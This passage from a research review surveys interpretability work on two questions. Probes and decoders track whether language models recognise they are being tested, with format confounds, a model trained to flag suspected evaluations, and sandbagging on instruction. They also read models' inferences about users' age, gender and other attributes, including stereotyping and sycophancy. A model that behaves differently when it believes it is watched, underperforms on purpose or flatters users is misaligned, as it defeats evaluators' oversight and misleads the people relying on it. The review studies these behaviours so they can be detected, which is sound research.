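Tests in these datasets usually look like benchmark questions, and ordinary requests usually look like chat. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two properties by building all four combinations:

- Test questions in benchmark format came from three standard benchmarks.
- For tests in casual format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
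- Ordinary requests in casual format were first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared.
- For ordinary requests in benchmark format, another language model rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

Devbunova trained a standard probe on only the first and third groups, after matching them for length, and a paired probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. Both probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

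| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe detects the template. It still classed almost all user messages as ordinary use after they were rewritten in a formal, academic tone without the template. The template's exact form also affects the results. The rewritten questions at first contained some pre-filled answers, and the probe classed only 55% to 70% of these questions as tests before Devbunova removed the answers.

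It is less clear what the paired probe detects. Its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could succeed by learning to recognise material from ShareGPT in either format. It also classed every prompt from the well-known safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, whereas a probe that had learned a general concept of being tested should have classed some of them as tests.

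The standard probe's 94.5% may still reflect the model's estimate accurately. Suppose that half of all prompts are tests, and that 90% of tests but only 2% of real requests are multiple-choice questions. An ideal observer who sees a multiple-choice question should put the probability of a test at 0.45/0.46, or about 98%. The observer would be wrong about nearly every rewritten user message, and so would a probe that read the observer's estimate perfectly.

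The model Devbunova probed seems to make the same mistake. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Devbunova's prompts to 32 models and asked them directly which were tests. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.491. Among prompts in benchmark format, it recognised over 90% of the tests but almost none of the ordinary requests as ordinary. Its answers therefore resemble the standard probe's readings much more than the paired probe's.

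Format also appears in models' explanations of their answers. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts and give reasons. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons from models below 5 billion parameters, and about 60% from models near 12 billion. These reasons may not match the computation behind the answers, but they suggest that format is part of the evidence these models use.

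Devbunova can therefore conclude that a probe trained to distinguish benchmarks from chat doesn't separate context from format, and that its accuracy isn't evidence that it detects a more abstract concept. The experiment did not test Nguyen and colleagues' direction, whose training pairs share a format. Nguyen and colleagues can conclude that a direction built from statements about testing carries over to other prompts, but results on SAD can't show whether context or format is the reason. Format is a confound when a probe is meant to detect a prompt's true source, but the model may base its own estimate of the source on format, so a probe that ignores format could miss that estimate.

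### Where the signal peaks and what changing it does

Nayan and colleagues also built Nguyen-style directions for every layer of 35 models. The best layer was at a median of 46% of the network's depth. Manek found that in Qwen and Gemma the best layer was late in smaller models and earlier in larger ones, for example at 97% of the depth with 3 billion parameters and 2% with 14 billion. However, the best layer found for any one model is unreliable. When *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* resampled the test prompts, a model's best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%.

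In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues trained logistic probes on SAD prompts and tested them on reworded versions of other SAD prompts. The probes' AUROC stayed at or above 0.98, even for a model whose own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8% with the rewording. The researchers conclude that models keep the distinction internally even when their behaviour stops reflecting it. But word counts alone are nearly enough to classify the original prompts, so the probes may be recognising topics and vocabulary that survived the rewording.

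To test whether models use the distinction between tests and ordinary use, Nayan and colleagues pushed the activations along the corresponding direction. Pushing at a single layer changed the AUROC of three models' answers by at most 0.017. Pushing at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had larger effects. The model became worse at telling tests from ordinary use, and its rate of complying with harmful requests moved by 7.5 percentage points. Random directions had no such effects. The distinction therefore seems to have some causal role, and the effect at one layer may be weak only because the rest of the network compensates.

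The role also depends on the task. Nguyen and colleagues instructed their model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, then tried to restore its accuracy by steering it with their probes. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. When a model is following an instruction to fail, its answers are unlikely to depend much on its estimate of whether it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates directions for recognising the situation from directions for choosing an action, because steering along a mixture of the two can change behaviour without changing the estimate.

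### What models represent and what they mention

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared probe readings with what six models wrote. They derived the probe's direction from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated WildChat prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. In the two Olmo models, whose training stages are public, the separation existed before instruction tuning, and the first stage of that tuning strengthened it.

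The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model judged 3,000 responses to MASK prompts from each model and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. Across these prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's reading and the judge's score was below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation was lower than that of random directions.

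Heidari and colleagues conclude that what a model represents can differ from what it verbalises. The low correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because there were so few mentions to predict. In the model with the most mentions, 6.1% of responses had a nonzero score, so even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would have a correlation of only about 0.41. In the model with the fewest, the share was 0.17%, which limits the correlation to about 0.07. Every prompt also came from one benchmark, so the probe had to detect differences between tests, which is harder than telling tests from chat.

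Steering the models towards the evaluator side of the direction made them mention testing more, by up to 1.5 points on the judge's 0-to-3 scale. But the direction came from prompts that name an evaluator, so it may partly promote talk about evaluators.

### A model trained to reveal its estimate

Donnelly and colleagues tried to label each prompt with the model's own estimate of whether it was being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about testing from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol.

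When the system prompt identified the model as a member of this family, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, 14.8% for WildChat and 5.0% for HarmBench. The HarmBench figure rose to 94.3% when the system prompt also announced an evaluation. Saying that the conversation was not an evaluation reduced the rate to below 1% on all 14 datasets tested. The symbol therefore depends on more than format. Without a statement either way, it mostly appears when a prompt has the signs of a test question that the original model also tends to mention.

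Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether methods built on the original model could predict the symbol before it appeared. They scored each method within one dataset at a time, so that no method could do well just by distinguishing benchmarks from chat. They tried ten linear probes and two other methods. The Jacobian Lens translates an activation into the words it makes more likely, and Activation Oracles are copies of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The table gives AUROCs just before the model starts to reason, for the best version of each method and for one published direction.

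| Dataset | Best linear probe | Published direction | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The high scores on BBH mean little because its prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The best linear probe was trained on the original model's reasoning, using passages that mention a test. The four directions built from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. The published direction in the table comes from the same earlier work as the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used, so a direction that separates a benchmark from chat can fail to predict which prompts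 a model treats as tests.

Yet the same direction was the most effective at changing the symbol's frequency. Pushing several layers towards evaluation raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing them towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can apparently influence the model's estimate without tracking how that estimate varies from prompt to prompt.

The symbol is an imperfect label. It rarely appeared in tasks where the model acts as an agent, even when the system prompt announced an evaluation, so its absence doesn't rule out that the model took its situation to be a test. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the model represents the distinction, which would put probes built on the original model at a disadvantage. The results also come from a single trained model.

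Results are more encouraging for other trained models. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied two models trained to use type hints, an optional notation in Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They resampled the models' reasoning to remove any mention of being tested, then applied probes trained only on prompts unrelated to coding. The probes still reached AUROCs of 0.81 in a Nemotron model and 0.71 in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. However, they scored higher in the model whose behaviour depended less on whether it was being tested. The Nemotron model's use of type hints was only 7 percentage points higher in tests than in ordinary use, compared with 65 points for the Qwen model.

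## Probes trained on users' known attributes

A model that estimates whether a request is a test may also estimate who is asking. Researchers call a model's inferences about its user a "user model". These inferences can change the model's answer, since a child and a retired engineer need different explanations of the same thing. The most direct way to look for a user model is to collect conversations with users whose age or gender is known, then train a probe to predict those attributes.

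### The first user-model probes

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They found no suitable collection of labelled chatbot conversations, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations. Each prompt gave an imaginary user an attribute, such as being male, and told the model to reflect it in the conversation.

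The researchers trained two kinds of logistic probe on the residual stream. For the reading probes, they added "I think the gender of this user is" (or the age, and so on) as a chatbot message at the end of each conversation and took the activation at the last token. For the control probes, which they meant to use for steering, they took the activation at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers. At the best layer, the reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on held-out conversations, and the control probes were right 91% to 96% of the time.

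Accuracy generally rose with depth, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. But the last token's activation contains almost no information about earlier words until attention has moved it there. Accuracy would therefore rise over the first layers even if the model only collected the words and inferred nothing from them.

### A classifier that sees only the words

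Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations without a language model, using only counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences. The last column shows how well the classifier did when trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Word classifier | Word classifier, new writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 groups) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
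| Gender (2 groups) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Education (3 groups) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status (3 groups) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The word classifier scores 0.91 to 0.98 from the user's messages alone. Every reading probe is within the classifier's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the classifier. Because the classifier leaves almost no room for a probe to score higher, Garg concludes that the probe scores can neither establish nor rule out a user model. The age probes' 95% accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B also came from synthetic conversations and is open to the same doubt.

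Garg attributes the lower scores in the last column partly to the classifier having learned GPT-3.5's style. That explanation fits age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations does better (0.93 and 0.97), but not gender, where such a classifier reaches only 0.77. Gender seems harder to infer from Llama-2-Chat's conversations than from GPT-3.5's, whichever the classifier was trained on. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on both models' conversations. Training them on one model's conversations and testing them on the other's would be more informative, because the word classifier's scores on that test leave room for a probe to score 0.10 to 0.24 higher.

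The probes' 98% accuracy on age also looks suspicious because GPT-4, which Chen and colleagues used to check the labels, agreed with the assigned age group only 88% of the time. It mostly confused neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat is unlikely to have estimated age better than GPT-4, so the probes probably reached 98% by learning where the models that wrote the conversations drew the line between groups, rather than by recovering Llama-2-Chat's own estimate.

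Some of the other results are better evidence of a user model. When Chen and colleagues let the chatbot finish the sentence "I think the gender of this user is", it was right 86% of the time. It was also above chance on socioeconomic status (77%), age (60%) and education (45%). Nobody had trained this readout on labels, so it could not have learned the writers' habits. The model can therefore infer these attributes when it completes a sentence about them, though it may not have inferred them beforehand. When a user simply asked about gender, the model was right only 10% of the time, because it declined to guess in 88% of conversations.

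Chen and colleagues also applied the gender probes, without retraining, to five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users. Averaged across men and women, accuracy was 0.85 for the reading probe and 0.70 for the control probe. Nobody had told these users to reflect their gender, but the labels came from tags they had chosen to display, and people who display their gender may also mention it more often. A word classifier trained on the synthetic conversations and tested on the same comments is still needed for comparison.

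### What steering adds

Chen and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of a probe's weight vector to the activations in ten layers while the model wrote its answer. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards one group the first time and the opposite group the second. GPT-4 then judged which answer suited which group, so guessing would succeed half the time.

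Steering with the control probes' directions succeeded on 28 to 30 of the 30 questions, depending on the attribute, and steering with the reading probes' directions succeeded on 24 to 28. Some effects were unexpected. When a user asked about travelling to Hawaii, the unsteered chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. When steered towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

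As in the small Mess3 network, a probe that predicts an attribute accurately doesn't necessarily steer the model well. Emneby and colleagues predicted the birth years of 8,000 people from Llama-2-7B's activations at their names. On the names used to train the probes, ordinary regression had a much lower error than ridge regression (0.07 against 0.25, where always guessing the average gives 1). They then replaced the part of the activation along each probe's direction with its value for another person, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. With ordinary regression, the error stayed at 13.7, the same as with no replacement. Ridge regression reduced it to 7.1. The less accurate of Chen and colleagues' two kinds of probe also steers better, though the pattern is milder.

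Steering therefore shows that the model's answers depend on these directions roughly as the labels suggest, which a word classifier could not show, but it doesn't establish that the model estimates users' attributes along them in ordinary conversation. A direction that makes words about retirement more likely would produce answers suited to older people, even in a model that never estimates anyone's age. The missing experiment is to remove the direction in conversations where the chatbot already tailors its answers and check whether the tailoring disappears.

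*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) avoids labels by starting from an inference the model has stated. In one example, a user mentions enjoying the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model has to fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style summary about them. The researchers then look for the individual neurons that led to the answer. This can show how the model infers gender when it has to fill in a field for it, but ordinary requests don't contain such a field.

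### Showing users the estimate

Chen and colleagues built the reading probes into a chat interface called TalkTuner. A dashboard beside the conversation showed the most likely group for each attribute, with a confidence percentage, and updated as the conversation went on. Users could also set an attribute themselves, which steered the model and produced a new answer. Nineteen people tried the system while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine.

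After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. All 19 participants had at least a college degree, 17 were under 35, and 11 were women. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would therefore have been right more often, about 86% of the time, assuming nobody was over 64.

The readings were also more accurate for men (70.4%, averaged over all turns) than for women (58.6%), though the sample is too small to establish a general difference. After one woman wrote "I don't own any dresses", the dashboard showed her as a man with some schooling, which suggests that the probe relied on stereotypes.

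The dashboard's mistakes are more informative than its overall accuracy. It classified one man who hadn't mentioned his gender as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting that he wear a dress. Chen and colleagues saw several cases where the probe was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's behaviour. These cases suggest that the probe reads the model's own estimate, but the evidence is anecdotal because Chen and colleagues don't report how often the chatbot's answers matched the probe's wrong readings.

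Participants also used the controls to look for bias. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and, after setting socioeconomic status to low, got an eight-day one. Three received more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Ten said their trust in the chatbot depended on whether its model of them was correct. Seven worried about privacy and five found the display uncomfortable, but most wanted to keep it. One participant said that if the user model was always there, they would rather be able to see and adjust it.

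### Stereotypes against stated identity

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that Chen and colleagues' synthetic users mostly reveal their attributes through stereotypes, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of stereotypes. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. The simulated user begins by stating an attribute, such as being 16, or by giving no information, and then makes six requests about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

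They trained linear probes on the introductions alone, with an extra class for introductions that give no information. The probes reached 100% accuracy on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, as expected when the text states the answer. The later turns, which were not in the training data, were a more informative test.

When users had not stated their race, stereotypes considerably changed the probes' classifications. Gemma's probe classified users as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When asked directly about the user's race, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. But when a user whose conversation included stereotypically Asian items asked Llama for a story about attending a festival of their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food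 and K-pop.

These readings may occur because the activations represent the user as Asian, or only because they represent that the conversation has been about Asian food. In the training introductions, the word "Asian" always described the user, so the probe was not trained to distinguish an Asian user from an Asian topic. The festival story fits both explanations. Some readings may also arise because the later turns differ so much from the introductions. In neutral conversations, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", although nothing suggested that the user was a child.

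Conversations are easier to interpret when the user does state an identity, because the ideal estimate is clear. Someone who says he is a man and then asks about clothing design is still almost certainly a man. Yet Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the stereotypes suggested a different group. Stereotypes also affected Gemma's results for most groups. For white users, non-binary users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe chose the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated one 24% to 39%.

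Gemma's behaviour changed in the same direction as the probe's predictions. When users asked for things that depend on gender without mentioning it, the stereotyped gender appeared in an additional 8% to 26% of answers. This agreement suggests that the probe detects something the model uses, because a probe that only tracked the truth would have kept predicting the group the user stated.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the estimate by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations. When they then inserted Chen and colleagues' "I think" sentence, the model gave the stated group the highest probability in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. It also mentioned that group more often in its answers. Adding too large a multiple made the model output only the group's name, which suggests that the added weights partly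 promote the word itself.

Steering was less successful at correcting what the models inferred about users who had not stated an attribute. When the question was indirect, steering towards the "no information" class made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often. The probe had learned this class from introductions that state no attribute, so its direction may represent that the user has not stated one. In that case, steering along it would not remove what the model had inferred from later messages.

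Other studies also find that a model's behaviour depends on the type of cue that signals a user's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group change a model's behaviour in only moderately similar ways, and that the measured difference between two groups can reverse from one cue to another. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) finds more agreement between cues on average, but stronger bias when the cue is very explicit. A probe trained on one kind of cue may therefore fail on another. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on explicit cues did poorly on natural chats.

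### When users don't reveal the attribute

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations with users who had reported their own attributes. One dataset, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. The other, the Community Alignment Dataset, has 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States.

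They first asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model than the ones they probed, to infer the attributes of PRISM users from the text. The table gives its micro-averaged F1 scores, which in this task are essentially the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Random guessing | Always the most common group | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi's lead over the most common group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 50.0 | 58.9 | 70.4 | +11.5 |
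| Gender | 33.3 | 49.8 | 58.6 | +8.8 |
| Marital status | 25.0 | 59.3 | 58.3 | −1.0 |
| Religion | 25.0 | 59.9 | 58.8 | −1.1 |
| Age | 33.3 | 52.8 | 50.5 | −2.3 |
| Ethnicity | 25.0 | 73.2 | 68.4 | −4.8 |
| Education | 33.3 | 59.7 | 33.0 | −26.7 |

Kimi beat random guessing on every attribute except education, but it did better than always guessing the most common group only on gender and English proficiency.

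The researchers also trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, keeping each participant's conversations together so that a probe couldn't score well by recognising individuals. They measured macro-averaged F1, which weights rare and common groups equally. With all groups included, the best scores were around 0.4. With two groups of equal size, where guessing gives about 0.5, the best were around 0.7, even though many of the pairs were extremes, such as people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. The probes generally did slightly better than both simple strategies in some of the later layers.

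These scores are far below Chen and colleagues' 0.94 to 0.98, but they don't show that the models lack a user model. Suppose that 40% of conversations make the user's gender certain and the rest contain no evidence of it. With equal numbers of men and women, the best possible accuracy is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

A perfect probe would score 0.7 on a model that made every inference the text allows. It would also score 0.7 on a model that inferred much less, if more of the conversations revealed the answer. For most of these users, the input lacks evidence of the attribute, so we can't learn much from the score about whether the model infers the attribute when it can, or whether the probe can read that inference.

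Kimi's results suggest that the messages contain little evidence of users' attributes, but they are a poor estimate of the highest possible accuracy because Kimi guessed the common groups too often and never classified anyone as over 55. Scarce evidence would help explain why the probes predicted English proficiency best, since almost any message contains some evidence of how well its author writes English, but a question about pasta may contain none of the author's age.

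Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested whether the models gave different groups different advice. They added questions about salaries, government benefits, law, medicine and politics to the end of each conversation. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

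The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice best. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries, and those about budgets or looking for a job led to lower ones. The table gives the average difference between Gemma's salary recommendations for two PRISM users.

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

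A change of topic adds about $180 to the difference, while a change of group adds at most $14. But topics vary by group. Younger PRISM users talked more about looking for work, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. A model can therefore treat groups differently without estimating anyone's age. Topic explains only part of the differences, since including it in the statistical model reduced the influence of the demographic features by about 14%.

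A probe could exploit the same correlation. If women ask about recipes more often than men, as they did in PRISM, a probe that detects recipes will predict gender better than chance. The study measured how well topic predicts advice but not how much of the probes' accuracy topic explains, so even their modest above-chance scores may not reflect the model's estimate of the user.

### Data that could settle the question

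Garg writes that a test for a user model needs conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away. The conversations must still contain evidence that a careful reader could use but a word classifier could not. *DAIQ* (2025), by contrast, asks models to infer the author's demographics from questions designed to be neutral, so the right response is to decline. Such questions can reveal a model's default assumptions, but no probe could recover a real person's age from them.

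Two users might both mention that their cousin is now 20. One adds, "My cousin was eight when I was born", and the other, "I was eight when my cousin was born". The two messages contain the same words, but the first user is 12 and the second is 28. Garg's classifier also counts word pairs, so a full dataset would need many such constructions, with phrasings and numbers balanced across age groups until the classifier scores close to chance. Each topic would also have to be equally common in every age group, as would each model used to write the conversations if they were synthetic.

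Researchers could then train a probe on users who state their age and test it on these conversations, using activations from the end of the user's message, before any question about age appears. Human readers could guess the ages of the same users to estimate the highest achievable accuracy. If the probe came close to that accuracy while the same kind of probe on an untrained network stayed near chance, the words alone could not explain the result.

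The dataset would also need users whose conversations suggest the wrong attributes, such as a parent who copies out a child's homework question without saying so. Even a good estimate based on the conversation would be wrong about such users, so a probe that reads the model's estimate should be wrong too, and the chatbot should answer as if the user were a child.

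## Readouts trained on the model's own beliefs about the user

When a parent copies out a child's homework question, the chatbot estimates that the user is a child. A survey of users would record the parent as an adult, so researchers have to get the label "child" from the model.

### Labels from what the model does next

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, infer the label from the model's later answers. They continue the conversation with a question that doesn't mention the attribute but whose answer depends on it, such as where to renew a driving licence. If the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. They call this assumption the model's revealed belief.

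To measure it, they sample several replies and give each one to another language model, GPT-4.1-mini. This judge picks the value of the attribute that the reply assumed, or "none of the above". They shuffle the options and average the judge's probabilities:

revealed belief in value a = average of P(reply assumes a), over replies and option orders

The revealed belief can differ from the model's confidence. A model that assigns a 60% probability to a user being a woman might recommend a dress every time, which would make its revealed belief close to 1.

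The wording of the follow-up question can also bias the model's answer. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For real conversations, they found only two requests that avoided a strong bias, one for a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user and one for an obituary. These worked only for gender, and only in the 8-billion-parameter model. They kept only the conversations for which both requests gave the same gender.

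### Labels from asking the model

After each conversation, Holmov and colleagues ask the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes, including the user's gender, income, emotional state and intent. Each attribute gets at least four versions of the question, with different wordings and option orders. They average the model's probabilities for the option letters across versions to get a full distribution for every attribute. The models rarely failed to answer.

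The model can only answer with one of the attribute's possible values, so it has to choose one even if it has no estimate. Llama-3.1-8B's answers put 94% of users at university level. The answers also vary with the question's wording. On average, 72% to 78% of the wordings produced the majority answer, depending on the model. A model answering at random would reach about 58% across these attributes, and 69% on those with two values. Agreement was much higher for the user's intent, at 92% to 95%.

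Direct questions can also fail badly. Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for the gender of real users, and its answers matched the users' own reports 26% of the time in free text and 6% in multiple choice. Six percent is far below chance, so the model presumably kept choosing an option that applied to few users, such as "non-binary". Holmov and colleagues studied only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their method might not work on larger models that avoid guessing users' gender.

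Both methods need a list of attributes chosen in advance. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) let the model choose the attributes. They told nine models to infer their top three "mental models" of a user and give a probability for each. For requests for personal advice and accounts of conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation". This suggests an explanation for sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

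They also had models score nine assumptions between 0 and 1, trained linear probes on the scores, and used the probes' directions to reduce sycophancy. Steering the model towards assuming that the user wants objectivity made it more sycophantic, the opposite of what they expected. A direction can therefore affect behaviour without having the effect its label suggests.

### A decoder that answers questions about activations

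Choi and colleagues wanted a readout that could handle attributes absent from its training data, so they used LatentQA, which trains one language model to answer questions about another's activations. This decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as what the model thinks the user's nationality is. The researchers replace the placeholders' activations with those from the conversation, then fine-tune the decoder to give the answer that matches the revealed belief.

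They built two datasets and adapted a third:

- SynthSys covers 80 attributes. A system prompt reveals something about the user, for example that she is a mother of two, and the user then asks a question whose answer depends on it. The decoder sees activations only from the user's question, so it can't simply read the system prompt.
- SelfDescribe contains 4,000 stereotypical first-person descriptions that hint at a gender, country, occupation or religion. Each one ends with a request for an infobox.
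- PRISM contains the real conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues also used.

For SynthSys, Choi and colleagues kept only examples in which the model's reply showed the intended assumption. This removed about four-fifths of the examples for the smaller model. The decoder therefore learned mostly from cases where the model visibly used what it had been told. Without the filter, the decoder generally read beliefs no better, and sometimes worse.

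Decoders that had never been trained on an attribute could often read it about as well as the model could report it when asked. They also did better than linear probes trained on SynthSys when the format changed. That comparison favours the decoders, because they used all the tokens of the user's message, while the probes used only five tokens from one layer.

On PRISM, the smaller model's decoder matched users' own reports of their gender in 61% of cases, while asking the model matched them in 56%. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief in 73% of cases, and predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on users' reports. If the decoder's two scores come from the same conversations, the 12-point difference comes entirely from those in which the model's assumption and the user's report differ, where the decoder matched the assumption more often. The 73% is less impressive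 if the model assumed that most users were the same gender. If it treated 70% of these users as men, a decoder that always answered "male" would score 70%.

The decoder might also be inferring the user's gender itself. It has billions of parameters and receives activations from every token of the user's message, so it may work out what the user wrote and guess the gender from that. A readout that shares the model's mistakes is normally good evidence against this explanation, but the evidence is weaker here because the decoder is a fine-tuned copy of the model and probably has the same stereotypes. A useful control would be to fine-tune another copy on the same questions but give it the text instead of the activations. If that copy also reached 73%, the decoder's score would not show that it reads the model's estimate.

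Some evidence suggests that such decoders can recover information that isn't in the input text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained them on a wider mix of tasks and found that they could recover facts that fine-tuning had put into a model, even when the input didn't mention them. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) passes the activations through a narrow bottleneck before they reach the decoder, which should reduce how much of the original text the decoder can use.

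Decoders' errors can also be hard to notice, because decoders answer fluently whether they are right or wrong. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), four decoders had to name a secret word from a set of 20, and at the best layer they were right between 33% and 56% of the time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuning a decoder on a specialised task can make it unable to detect particular concepts instead of better at reading them. A decoder's failure to report an assumption is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't made it.

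### Steering through the decoder

To test whether the model uses what the decoder reads, Choi and colleagues changed the activations until the decoder gave a different answer. For example, to make the decoder read a Swiss user as Lebanese, they wrote ten questions with answers that fit Lebanon. They then adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give those answers. They put the changed activations back into the model and measured its revealed belief again.

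The effect of steering depended on which layers the decoder could read. One version read only layer 15 of the smaller model, and another read every layer. Both were about equally good at reading beliefs. Steering with the one-layer version changed the decoder's own answers but mostly didn't change the model's behaviour. Steering with the all-layer version changed the model's behaviour for most pairs of attribute values.

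Editing at layer 15 probably steers the model poorly in part because the first 15 layers have already passed information about the user to later tokens, which the edit can't undo. However, a decoder that read the attention keys and values at every layer, instead of the residual stream, was just as accurate as the one-layer version and steered just as poorly. A decoder trained on a more general set of questions read SelfDescribe almost perfectly, but it also steered much worse.

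The steering experiments tested a narrow range of behaviour. They all used SelfDescribe, with up to ten examples for each pair of values. For gender, the researchers measured the model's behaviour by the word it put in the infobox's gender field. The all-layer decoder's answers and the model's behaviour changed together for gender, but less closely for other attributes.

### Neurons behind an inference

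Steering through the decoder is a somewhat circular test, since the decoder chooses the edit. Choi and colleagues also changed individual neurons without using the decoder. They traced which neurons led the model to write a particular country in the infobox, and selected 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they increased the activity of one country's neurons while the model read the user's description, the model became more likely to name that country. The decoder's answers changed correspondingly, although it had never been trained on such edits.

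This is the best evidence that the decoder does more than reconstruct the text, because the text stayed the same. But the neurons may represent France in general rather than the belief that the user is French, in which case turning them up could make both the model and the decoder more likely to mention France. It would help to ask the model about something unrelated to the user and check whether it also mentions France then.

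*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* examines how the model fills in the gender field of such an infobox. It estimates how much each neuron's activity contributed to the output, then calculates an AUROC for how well that contribution separates one gender from the others.

One neuron perfectly separated examples with male users from the rest. It accounted for 5.2% of the output score on average when the user was male and 1.0% otherwise. The best neurons for non-binary users had AUROCs of 0.999 or more, while the best for women had 0.90.

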